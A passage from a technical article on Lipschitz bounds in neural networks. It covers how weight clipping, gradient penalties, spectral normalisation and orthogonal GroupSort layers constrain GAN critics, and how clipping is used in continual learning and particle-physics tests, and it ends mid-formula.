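One network that weight clipping allows reaches this bound. Its weights are all 0.01 and its biases are all zero. If the input is a vector of 512 ones, each unit in the first layer outputs 512 × 0.01 = 5.12. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so each layer multiplies the values by 5.12, and after three layers every output is about 134. This network is useless, since every unit computes a multiple of the same sum, but it shows that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the weights.

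If every weight still has size 0.01 but its sign is random, the spectral norm of a large matrix is close to c(√m + √n) by random matrix theory, which is 0.45 here. The product bound for three layers is then about 0.09. This is lower than before by a factor of 1,448, even though the clipping threshold and the weight sizes are the same.

The two matrices differ in how the stretching is distributed. A matrix's squared singular values add up to the same total as its squared entries, and that total is equal for the two matrices. When the entries are identical, a single direction accounts for the whole total, whereas random signs spread it over 512 directions, so that each has only a small share. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) similarly uses random matrix theory to express the product bound in terms of a network's width, its depth and the variance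 of its weights.

For L square layers of width n, the first figure is (cn)^L and the second is (2c√n)^L, so the first is (√n/2)^L times the second.

| Layers | Width | Bound with all weights 0.01 | Bound with random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 | 134 | 0.09 | 1,448 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 69,000 | 2.1 | 33,000 |
| 1 | 512 | 5.12 | 0.45 | 11 |
| 10 | 512 | 12 million | 0.0004 | 34 billion |

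At width 512, each added layer multiplies one bound by 5.12 and the other by 0.45, so the first grows with depth and the second shrinks. A clipping threshold of 0.01 therefore doesn't prevent a deep network from becoming extremely steep or almost flat.

A loose bound can make a Wasserstein GAN greatly underestimate the distance. Li, Zaheer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Point Cloud GAN* that dividing the critic's score gap by a valid K gives a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance. If the smallest K known to be valid is 134 and the critic's own constant is 0.09 or less, the estimate is less than a thousandth of the true distance. They also found the clipping threshold hard to choose in practice, because a small one limits what the network can represent and a large one causes numerical problems.

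The different layer shapes in real networks add a further difficulty. For example, a critic might take the 12,288 numbers of a 64 by 64 colour image as input and have two hidden layers of 512 units and one output.

| Weight matrix | Largest norm at c = 0.01 | Norm with random signs | Threshold that caps the norm at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 512 by 12,288 | 25 | 1.3 | 0.0004 |
| Second, 512 by 512 | 5.12 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
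| Last, 1 by 512 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.044 |

A clipping threshold small enough for the first weight matrix would be about 110 times smaller than the last matrix requires. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* accounts for this difference by setting a separate threshold for each layer.

### Small weights are not the same as small stretch

The largest entry of a matrix, in absolute value, cannot exceed its spectral norm. Clipping at 0.01 therefore leaves every matrix with a norm of 0.01 or less unchanged, along with some matrices with norms as high as 5.12. For norms between those values, whether clipping changes a matrix depends on how its entries are arranged.

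The 512 by 512 identity matrix leaves its input unchanged, so its norm is 1. Clipping at 0.01 reduces its diagonal entries from 1 to 0.01, which makes the layer's output 100 times smaller. A matrix of the same size with every entry equal to 0.01 stretches some inputs by a factor of more than five, but clipping doesn't change it.

Clipping can even increase a layer's spectral norm. The 512 by 512 matrix with 0.9961 on the diagonal and −0.0039 everywhere else is a reflection, so it preserves the length of every vector and has norm 1. Each row adds up to −1, because the diagonal entry cancels about half the sum of the other 511. Clipping at 0.01 cuts the diagonal entry to 0.01, which removes most of this cancellation. Each row then adds up to −1.986, so the matrix stretches the all-ones vector by a factor of 1.986 and its norm has nearly doubled.

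The effect of clipping also depends on which weights a network uses to represent a function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, 0.02 · ReLU(0.005x) and 0.01 · ReLU(0.01x) are equal, but clipping the weights at 0.01 halves the first and does not change the second.

### How far product bounds lie above measured sensitivity

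Even if each layer's spectral norm is known exactly rather than bounded from the size of its entries, the product of the norms can be far too large, as it was for ResNet50, where Khromov and Singh found the gap of about 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. From epoch 60 to epoch 90, it grew roughly with the seventh power of training time, while the largest sampled gradient norm grew roughly with the square root. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, by contrast, training raised the two by similar factors, 63 for the sampled norm and 66 for the product bound.

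Khromov and Singh also looked for steeper points that their sample might have missed. On small convolutional networks, they altered the images to cause large changes in output, which changed the estimate by at most 6%. For ResNet18, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest gradient norms, and the norms less than doubled. The product bound is therefore probably very loose, at least near the data.

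Depth is the main cause of the bound's looseness, as a comparison with random networks shows. In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied networks with d inputs, one output, L hidden layers of equal width N and random Gaussian weights, scaled so that a layer preserves squared length on average. For very wide networks without biases, they proved that the Lipschitz constant K is, with high probability, within a constant factor of √(d · ln(eL)). Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this expression by a factor of 1.8. It raises the product bound by a factor of more than 11,000, because the product then includes nine more square matrices, each with a norm of about 2.83. Earlier proofs for deep networks with biases had also given upper bounds that grew exponentially with depth. For common bias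 distributions, Dirksen and colleagues proved an upper bound that grows no faster than the square root of depth.

Several things make the product too large:

- **Activation slopes.** *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product bound holds for any activation with constant 1, so it makes no use of the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the product bound is 5.1. Allowing any slopes between 0 and 1 gives 3, and the true constant is 1.
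- **Dead units.** Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)). The product bound is a million, but the output is always 0, and so is the constant.
- **Biases.** Weights alone don't determine K. Take one input, 512 hidden ReLU units and one output, with every weight 0.01 in size, all incoming weights positive and half the outgoing ones negative. The product bound is 0.051. If the biases are all equal, the units cancel and K is 0, but with other biases K is 0.026.

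The dead-unit example also contradicts a lower bound in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, according to which K is at least the Lipschitz constant of the same network without its activations. That constant is a million in this example. The bound does hold for some choice of biases, because large enough positive biases make every ReLU active near the origin, so the network is linear there.

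Khromov and Singh didn't measure any networks with clipped weights. Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to fit a narrow spike under different clipping thresholds, and those with larger thresholds fitted its sharp detail better. This suggests that clipping limits how steep a network can become, but it doesn't show how close K came to the formula's bound.

### Training against the product bound

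Kuang and colleagues argue that how loose the bound is depends partly on how the network is trained. They trained a ReLU classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units on the MNIST handwritten digits until it reached at least 97% test accuracy. Its product bound was 26.78. Rescaling the hidden units, which doesn't change the function, cut the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that can exploit the limited slope of ReLU, gave 17.88 in nearly five minutes. Rescaling had closed a little over half of the gap between the product bound and the semidefinite bound. Guaranteeing a bound of 26.78 by clipping would require keeping every weight in a network of this shape within about ±0.031.

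Next they added the product bound, multiplied by an adjustable coefficient μ, to the usual training loss. Every 200 steps, they multiplied μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ rose when the bound was above the target and fell when it was below.

They also replaced ReLU with an activation that turns each hidden value z into the pair (cos z, sin z). The squares of the two slopes always sum to 1, so no unit can go dead, and suitable weights on the two outputs can have the same effect as a bias.

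Penalising the product bound should tighten it, because many sets of weights give the same function and the penalty favours those with a smaller bound. For example, multiplying a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1 by one with entries 0.1 and 1 gives the identity. The identity has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product bound for these weights is 10. Kuang and colleagues prove that minimising the product makes the bound exact, but only for networks that have no activations and must reproduce their input. For ordinary networks, the evidence is experimental.

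The MNIST classification experiments used ten targets for K between 10 and 100. Cosine-sine networks trained against the product bound had the lowest training loss at every target except the three tightest, where a different method did best. The method in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) builds a semidefinite guarantee into the weights and lets the norms of individual layers exceed 1 while K stays at 1. At K = 100, this method had 2.5 times the loss of the cosine-sine networks. ReLU networks trained against the product bound had 7.5 times the loss of Wang and Manchester's method at K = 10, but about a quarter less loss at K = 100. Test accuracy hardly differed, staying between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target.

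A second MNIST experiment shows more clearly how tight the bound became. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and held each one to K ≤ 1 in a norm learned along with the weights. They then searched for pairs of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The product bound was 1.3 to 1.9 times the largest ratio found for the cosine-sine networks, and 1.9 to 4 times for ReLU networks trained in the same way. The true gap may be smaller, since the search can miss the steepest pair. Even a factor of four is far smaller than the 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, but these autoencoders had only three layers of weights and would have had a much smaller gap to begin with.

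## What went wrong with clipping the critic, and what replaced it?

Weight clipping made the critics in Wasserstein GANs too simple, and in deep critics it made the gradients explode or vanish. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) documented both problems within months of the first Wasserstein GAN paper and proposed penalising the critic's gradient instead. Arjovsky, who had introduced clipping, was a co-author. Other researchers then developed spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix, and orthogonal layers, which don't shrink the gradient as it passes back through them. Most of the experiments comparing these methods date from 2017 to 2021 and used small images, so their scores help rank the methods but don't show how good image generators are today.

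### What clipped critics learn

Gulrajani and colleagues first trained critics to optimality on two-dimensional toy data. Instead of training a generator, they used a fixed distribution, the real data with Gaussian noise of variance 1 added. Critics with clipped weights learned very simple functions that missed the finer structure of the data, while critics trained with the gradient penalty captured it. Clipping also drove the weights towards the two ends of the allowed interval, −c and c, and the gradient penalty did not.

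The weights pile up because the score gap grows in proportion to the critic's slope, so training raises the slope until the weights reach their limits, ±c. *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov, 2017) proves that a ReLU network reaches the greatest slope these limits allow only if each input has the same weight, c or −c, in every first-layer unit and all later weights equal c. Such a critic responds only to one signed sum of the inputs.

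The mismatch makes the distance estimate inaccurate even for a linear critic, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Clipping limits its Lipschitz constant to c√2, which it reaches only when both weights are at their limits. In the parallel-lines example, the generated points are offset horizontally by θ from the real ones, so the largest score gap is cθ. Dividing by c√2 gives 0.71θ instead of the true distance, θ. With 12,288 inputs, as in a 64 by 64 colour image, and a difference in only one of them, the estimate would be 111 times too small.

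Training maximises the critic's gap, so it can produce a steep, simple function instead of a shallower one of the right shape. The shallower critic would still give the generator the right directions, since only its scale would be wrong.

Clipping made gradients explode or vanish in deep critics. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a generator and a critic with 12 layers each on the Swiss Roll, a set of points along a spiral, with clipping thresholds c of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. At every threshold, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer on the way back to the input. If the weights stay at ±c, each layer scales the gradient by a factor proportional to c, so a tenfold change in c can change the gradient by a factor of 10¹² over 12 layers. Very few thresholds can therefore work, and they differ between architectures.

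Other limits on the weights, including weight decay and a cap on their overall norm, caused similar problems. Batch normalisation, which the original Wasserstein GAN experiments used in the critic, helped somewhat, but very deep critics often still failed to converge. Gulrajani and colleagues did not claim that each problem always occurs.

### The gradient penalty

The gradient penalty acts directly on the critic's gradient norm, whose largest value is the Lipschitz constant, and leaves the weights free. The critic f minimises

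E_gen[f(x)] − E_real[f(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²].

The first two terms are the usual score gap with its sign reversed. The third is the penalty, with weight λ = 10 in all of Gulrajani and colleagues' experiments, from toy data to large image networks. The penalty is 10 · 0.1² = 0.1 where the gradient norm is 1.1, and 2.5 where it is 1.5. It is also 2.5 where the norm is 0.5, because this two-sided version penalises norms below 1 as well as above.

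Checking the gradient everywhere is impossible, so the method checks it at random points between real and generated samples. Each point is x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃, where x is a real sample, x̃ is a generated sample and ε is a random number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.25, for example, x̂ lies a quarter of the way from the generated sample to the real one.

A theorem about the best possible critic motivates both the target of 1 and the choice of points. Let d be the distance between a generated point x and a real point y that the optimal transport plan pairs up. By the duality theorem, the best critic f satisfies f(y) − f(x) = d for almost every such pair. Since f can't rise by more than 1 per unit of distance, it must rise at exactly that rate along the whole segment from x to y. Wherever f is differentiable on that segment, its gradient therefore has a component of 1 in the direction of y. The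 gradient's norm is at most 1, so it has no other component and is the unit vector pointing from x to y.

The penalty adds computation, because training needs the gradient of a gradient. It is also incompatible with batch normalisation in the critic, which makes each output depend on the whole batch, while the penalty treats each input separately. Gulrajani and colleagues recommended layer normalisation instead, which works on one example at a time.

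### How much better the penalty was

Their largest experiment compared the gradient penalty with the standard GAN, not with clipping. They drew 200 architectures at random, varying the depth, width, activations and normalisation of both networks, and trained each one both ways on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They measured success with the Inception score, which rises when a trained image classifier is confident about each image and when the images cover many classes.

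| Minimum Inception score | Successes with gradient penalty | Successes with standard GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 192 |
| 3 | 198 | 111 |
| 5 | 189 | 42 |
| 7 | 109 | 6 |

A standard DCGAN scored 7.24 on this test, so 7 was a respectable score at the time. Gulrajani and colleagues designed the set to show where their method works and warned that it is not representative.

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" also compared the gradient penalty with clipping in two experiments. The first used the LSUN bedroom photographs to train a DCGAN and six variants of it, including one with 101-layer networks, with the gradient penalty, clipping and two other kinds of GAN. Judging by the look of the samples, only the gradient penalty trained every architecture successfully with one set of hyperparameters. The second used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. With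 the same optimiser and learning rate, the penalty reached a better Inception score than clipping in fewer updates. It was slower than an ordinary DCGAN in hours of computation, but its score was steadier at the end.

### Only at sampled points, and only above 1

A gradient penalty limits the critic's slope only at the points it samples, so the critic can be steeper elsewhere. Because the penalty is soft, it does not guarantee a gradient norm of 1 even at those points. The sampled region also moves as the generator changes. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that this movement can destabilise training, and in their experiments Wasserstein GANs with the penalty failed at high learning rates.

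Petzka and colleagues object to the target gradient norm of 1. The theorem applies to pairs from the optimal transport plan, but the algorithm draws its real and generated samples independently, so most of its pairs are not matched in that plan. There is no reason to expect a gradient norm of 1 at every point between those pairs. The theorem also assumes that the best critic is differentiable, and it often isn't. Suppose the only real point is 0 and the generator produces −1 and 1 equally often. The best critic is 1 − |x|, which has a kink at 0. A smooth approximation has slope 0 at its peak, where the two-sided penalty with λ = 10 is 10.

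Their alternative penalises only gradients above 1:

λ · E[(max(0, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1))²].

The penalty doesn't need to push the slope up to 1, because training the critic to widen the score gap already does that. Gulrajani and colleagues had tested this one-sided penalty on 174 random architectures and preferred the two-sided one, which scored higher in 100 trials against 77. These counts add up to 177, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, and they thought the one-sided penalty would probably do better in some settings.

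Petzka and colleagues found such settings on the Swiss Roll, a toy dataset. With λ = 10, the two-sided penalty produced neither a good critic nor a good generator, while the one-sided penalty produced a good critic within a few iterations. Lowering λ to 1 stabilised the two-sided version. The one-sided version worked about equally well at 1, 10 and much higher values. They also estimated the true Wasserstein distance during training by pairing 500 real points with 500 generated points so that the total distance between pairs was as small as possible. At λ = 5, this estimate was smaller and steadier with the one-sided penalty.

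On CIFAR-10, they trained the same networks as Gulrajani and colleagues and recorded the best Inception score of each run.

| Penalty weight λ | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The one-sided penalty does better in every row, by 0.04 to 0.27, but the reported spread is around 0.1 and reflects variation across sets of images, not across repeated training runs. The one-sided scores also vary almost as much with λ as the two-sided ones, so the one-sided penalty's lower sensitivity to λ is much clearer on toy data than on photographs. With λ = 5, the part of the two-sided penalty that came from gradients below 1 almost disappeared, so where the two-sided version worked well, it behaved much like the one-sided version.

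### Spectral normalisation

Miyato and colleagues constrained the weights again, but limited how much each matrix can stretch a vector instead of the size of its largest entry. Before each use, spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix W by its spectral norm, which is this maximum stretch. Every layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so by the product bound the network's constant is at most 1 for all inputs, including those far from any sample.

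Computing the exact norm at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates it by power iteration, another name for the power method. It stores one vector for each layer and runs a single round per training step, which is enough because the weights change only slightly between steps and the stored vector is already close to the right direction. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, because the matrix stretches no unit vector by more than that, so the rescaled matrix has a norm of 1 or slightly above. Miyato and colleagues measured values between 1 and about 1.05. For convolutional layers, they rearranged the filters into an ordinary matrix, whose norm differs from the layer's true norm by a factor that depends on the layer's design. The guaranteed Lipschitz bound for a convolutional critic is therefore a fixed constant, not exactly 1.

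Clipping forces each layer to trade how far it can stretch its input against how many directions it can stretch. A 512 by 512 layer clipped at 0.01 can stretch an input by at most 5.12, and only if it acts on a single direction. If it treats all 512 directions equally, it can stretch each by only 0.23. A layer near the maximum therefore loses nearly everything about its input except one or two features. Spectral normalisation avoids this trade-off, because a layer with a spectral norm of 1 can still pass all 512 directions at full length, as the identity matrix does. Miyato and colleagues found that the first five layers of trained discriminators concentrated their stretch in a few directions under clipping and spread it much more broadly under spectral normalisation.

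The table shows each method's best result on CIFAR-10 across six optimiser settings. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a classifier's internal features for real and generated images, and lower is better.

| Method | Loss | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping, c = 0.01 | standard GAN | 6.41 | 42.6 |
| Gradient penalty | Wasserstein | 6.68 | 40.2 |
| Gradient penalty | standard GAN | 6.93 | 37.7 |
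| Orthonormal regularisation | standard GAN | 7.40 | 29.0 |
| Spectral normalisation | standard GAN | 7.42 | 29.3 |
| Real photographs | | 11.24 | 7.8 |

Orthonormal regularisation, an earlier method, adds a loss term that pushes all of a matrix's singular values towards 1. It matched spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 but plateaued earlier on ImageNet. Spectral normalisation also trained much faster than the gradient penalty and worked better at high learning rates. Miyato and colleagues combined clipping with the standard GAN loss, so the clipping row does not test the original Wasserstein GAN.

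### Orthogonal layers and sorting

A network of layers with norm 1 is 1-Lipschitz, but it may be unable to represent the 1-Lipschitz function needed for training. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Dividing each of its two weight matrices by its spectral norm, √2, changes the output to |x|/2, which has half the slope the constraint allows.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proved that a network is linear if every weight matrix has norm at most 1, the activations are increasing functions with Lipschitz constant 1 applied to each entry separately, and the gradient norm is 1 almost everywhere. In a ReLU network, the gradient is a product of weight matrices and on–off patterns. The matrices cannot lengthen it, and a unit that switches off removes part of it, so a gradient norm of 1 requires every unit that contributes to the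 output to stay on. A ReLU network whose units are always on is linear. The best critic for a Wasserstein GAN has a gradient norm of 1 almost everywhere on the lines between matched points, so the constraint excludes the functions that training needs.

Their solution, GroupSort, replaces ReLU with an activation that splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting reorders the gradient's entries without changing the gradient's length. With groups of two, the network can represent the absolute value function at full slope. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the first entry from the second and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and both weight matrices have norm 1.

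The weight matrices must not shrink the gradient either, so Anil and colleagues make them orthonormal, with every singular value equal to 1. They use Björck orthonormalisation, which repeatedly replaces a matrix A with A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)). Each round changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Around 15 rounds give a close approximation, but running that many at every training step is too slow for wide layers. They therefore use two or three rounds per step and 15 or more at the end of training, so the guarantee is tight only for the finished network.

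Anil and colleagues tested how much the constraint limits different networks by using them to estimate Wasserstein distances known to be exactly 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, a ReLU network gave 0.51, a network that sorts its activations in pairs gave 0.87, and one that sorts each whole layer gave 1.00. Increasing the depth to seven layers raised the ReLU network's estimate only to 0.60. They then trained a GAN on handwritten digits, froze the generator, and used different 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the distance between its images and the data. A ReLU network gave 0.95 with spectral normalisation and 1.40 with orthonormal weights. A network with orthonormal weights that sorts activations in groups of nine gave 2.31. Each estimate is a lower bound on the true distance, so the highest is the closest, and the spectrally normalised ReLU network missed more than half of the distance.

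Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set when the weights are constrained by limiting the sum of absolute values in each row. They left open whether this also holds when the spectral norm is limited instead. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a family of 1-Lipschitz residual networks that includes GroupSort, with layers only three units wider than the input.

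### Better distances, worse images

The methods so far are meant to enforce the constraint more accurately, on the assumption that a better estimate of the Wasserstein distance makes a better generator. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) disputes that assumption.

They first tested how well the gradient penalty estimates the distance. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, whose exact distance was 41.21, and trained critics on them for 300,000 updates, far more than the few updates between generator steps in ordinary training. Because a critic's slope could exceed 1, they divided its score gap by the largest gradient norm they found. The estimates were about ten times too small for every setting they tried. The true Lipschitz constant may be larger than the largest sampled gradient, in which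 case the estimates should be even smaller. Even for a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters in the plane, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the estimate.

A different method, the c-transform, estimates the distance much better. It leaves the critic f unconstrained and gives each generated image y a second score, the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ − f(x) over a batch of images x. This score and f(x) then add up to at most the distance between x and y, as the duality requires. Stanczuk and colleagues trained generators on photographs of faces with both methods. The c-transform estimated the distance between batches very accurately but produced blurry faces, while the gradient penalty gave poor estimates but realistic faces. The gradient penalty's loss also did not fall as the images improved, although Gulrajani and colleagues had seen their loss converge on bedroom photographs.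 A falling loss is therefore not a dependable sign of progress.

Part of the reason is that a batch is a poor sample of a distribution. With n samples in d dimensions, the error in the estimated distance shrinks like n^(−1/d). One study estimated the dimension of these image collections at roughly 20, and at d = 20, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated from simulations with Gaussian data that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

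Minimising the distance between batches can also favour the wrong images. In high dimensions, two random samples from the same distribution are usually farther from each other than either is from the average. A batch of real faces was therefore farther from another batch of real faces than from a batch of copies of the average face, so a perfect generator would have a worse loss than one that always produced that blurred average. Stanczuk and colleagues also blame pixel-by-pixel distance. By this measure, a photograph of a person can be farther from one of the same person in different light than from a photograph of something else.

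In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) also use the c-transform, but they report accurate distances together with competitive images on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. An accurate estimate therefore doesn't always ruin the images, at least on small and simple datasets. Their result does not show that accuracy improves images, though, and the evidence against that idea is still stronger.

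If the distance isn't what makes Wasserstein GANs work, the Lipschitz constraint probably is. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, the gradient penalty improved the standard GAN and scored better with the standard loss than with the Wasserstein loss (6.93 against 6.68), even though the theory of the standard loss doesn't require a 1-Lipschitz discriminator. Stanczuk and colleagues saw the same effect on a low-dimensional task, where a discriminator built from GroupSort layers improved both a standard and a Wasserstein GAN.

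Miyato and colleagues suggest a reason. Before its final sigmoid, the best discriminator in a standard GAN outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the real and generated densities, and the slope of this function can be very large. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means 1 apart and standard deviations of 0.01, the slope is 1/0.01² = 10,000 everywhere. The sigmoid turns that into a sudden jump that is flat on both sides, so most generated points receive no useful gradient. Limiting the slope spreads the jump out and makes it harder for the discriminator to rely on differences between real and generated images that are too small to see.

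### GAN regularisers in 2025 and 2026

Once the aim is stable training and not an accurate distance, a gradient norm of 1 is no longer a natural target. Suppose the generator already matches the data perfectly. The discriminator should then be flat, because any slope would push the generator away from the right answer. A two-sided penalty centred on 1 still rewards a slope, which is why Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, reject it. They use two penalties centred on zero, R₁ and R₂:

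R₁ = (γ/2) · E_real[‖∇D(x)‖²] and R₂ = (γ/2) · E_gen[‖∇D(x)‖²],

where γ sets the strength. R₁ flattens the discriminator D at real images and R₂ flattens it at generated ones. They combine these penalties with a relativistic loss, which scores each generated image by comparison with a real one. They proved that training with this loss and either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution, and that without a penalty it sometimes does not.

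In practice, they needed both penalties. They trained small networks on StackedMNIST, an image set with 1,000 equally common types, and counted how many types the generator produced. With R₁ alone, training diverged under both the standard and the relativistic loss, and changing γ between 0.1 and 100 did not prevent this for the relativistic loss. With both penalties, the generator produced 693 types under the standard loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss.

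The full R3GAN model reached an FID of 2.75 on face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN of similar size. Most of the gain over a simplified baseline came from modernising the architecture. In short training runs, changing the loss lowered the FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, and the new architecture then lowered it to 7.05.

Several later projects use the same kind of loss. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) trains a GAN as a baseline, with both zero-centred penalties, and lowers their strength from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. *GAS* (2025), which speeds up sampling from diffusion models, adopts the R3GAN loss. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) approximates R₁ and R₂ with finite differences, which measure how much the output changes over a small step and avoid the compute-intensive gradient of a gradient. *RelA-Diffusion* (2026), a method for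 synthesising medical PET scans from MRI, also penalises the gradient at both real and generated images.

The older methods are also still in use. *Separate Universe Super-Resolution Emulator* (2026) keeps a Wasserstein-style gradient penalty for a 1-Lipschitz discriminator, but applies it only once every eight batches to save time. *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026) uses spectral normalisation in a GAN that designs structural shells. Of these recent discriminators, only the spectrally normalised one has a Lipschitz bound that holds for every input. The others are penalised only at sampled points, which has evidently been enough to train them.

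## Where are weights still clipped or bounded during training, and what does it cost?

Researchers still clip weights in some fields that don't require an exact Lipschitz constant. In continual and reinforcement learning, clipping keeps the weights small so that a network can continue to learn. In particle physics, it keeps a fitted function smooth enough for a statistical test to work. The main drawback in both is the effort of finding a good threshold. The drawback is much greater for transformers, where researchers instead limit the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A transformer trained on web text with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, against 39% for an unconstrained baseline.

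### Keeping a network able to learn

Networks trained for a long time on changing data often lose plasticity, meaning they fit each new task less well than the last. Reinforcement learning agents can also suffer policy collapse, in which performance improves for a while and then gets worse with further training. Both problems tend to come with growing weights. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues tested clipping as a remedy in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

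The usual remedies pull every weight towards a fixed value at every step, which is zero for weight decay and the weight's initial value for L2 Init. Either can erase something useful that the network has learned. Clipping changes a weight only when it would otherwise leave the allowed interval.

Elsayed and colleagues scale each layer's clipping range to its starting weights. If a layer's weights start randomly between −s and s, they clip its weights and biases to the range from −κs to κs after every update, with the same κ for all layers. At κ = 1, no weight can leave its starting range. In their example, s = 1/√n for a layer with n inputs, which is 0.036 for 784 inputs and 0.082 for 150.

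With this choice of s, a layer's largest possible spectral norm, c√(mn), becomes κ√m, where m is the number of outputs. One of their networks has layers with 300, 150 and 10 outputs, so its Lipschitz constant is at most κ³ · √(300 · 150 · 10), which is about 671 at κ = 1 and 5,400 at κ = 2. Any benefit of clipping at these thresholds therefore probably comes from the small weights themselves rather than the guaranteed bound.

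They also argue that clipping limits how much any training update can change the network's output. This matters for reinforcement learning methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which become unstable when the new policy differs too much from the old one. Their proof has a gap because it applies a theorem about changes in the input to changes in the weights. For example, the one-weight network f(x) = wx with w clipped at 0.1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.1, so the proof implies that moving w by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.01. At x = 50, the output changes by 5. The conclusion does hold on any bounded set of inputs, because the output is a continuous function of the weights and the weights stay in a closed box. But the resulting limit has to cover a jump between opposite corners of the box, so it is far too loose to explain why small updates would be stable.

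The experiments give better evidence than the theorem. In one group, Elsayed and colleagues trained a network on a million examples, one at a time, using each only once. They shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits every 5,000 examples, which made 200 successive tasks. Plain SGD and Adam, two standard optimisers, lost accuracy over the tasks, while clipping and almost all the other remedies maintained it. The researchers then shuffled the labels of two other image collections every 2,500 examples and left the images unchanged, so features from earlier tasks stayed useful. The other remedies kept accuracy steady, but only clipping kept improving it, which fits the idea that pulling weights towards a fixed point erases useful features.

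Another experiment trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the other half. The resulting model was less accurate on test images than one trained on all the data at once. Clipping the weights once, between the two halves, removed the gap.

To study policy collapse, they trained PPO agents to control simulated robots. With Adam alone, performance eventually dropped, and successive policies differed more and more. With clipping, the agents kept improving, successive policies stayed close, and fewer units were stuck near the ends of their output range. They showed only environments where PPO collapses, so we can't tell whether clipping hurts in the others. They also trained two Atari-playing agents, DQN and Rainbow, with one gradient update per game step, ten times the default. After 10 million frames, both did poorly without clipping and much better with it.

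The best κ varied a lot between these experiments:

| Experiment | Values of κ tried | Best κ | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels, SGD | 1 to 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Shuffled pixels, Adam | 1 to 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Two halves of CIFAR-10, clipping at every step | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Two halves of CIFAR-10, clipping once | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Simulated robots, PPO | 1, 3, 5 | 3, or 5 for one robot | 30 |
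| Atari, DQN and Rainbow | 1, 5 | 1 | 5 |

Some of the best values lie at the edge of the range they tried, so better ones may exist outside it. They expect clipping to reduce the expressive power of large networks only slightly, because their weights barely move during training, but they didn't test this.

### Clipping until a test statistic follows its expected distribution

Particle physicists clip weights to make a statistical test reliable. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider compare recorded collisions with the predictions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. One method, the New Physics Learning Machine, looks for any difference between the two without assuming what a new particle would look like. It trains a small network h to estimate the logarithm of how many times more common each kind of collision event x is in the data than in a reference sample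 that follows the Standard Model.

The test statistic t is twice the largest log-likelihood ratio that the network can reach:

t = 2 · max over h of [ sum of h(x) over the observed events − extra events that h predicts ]

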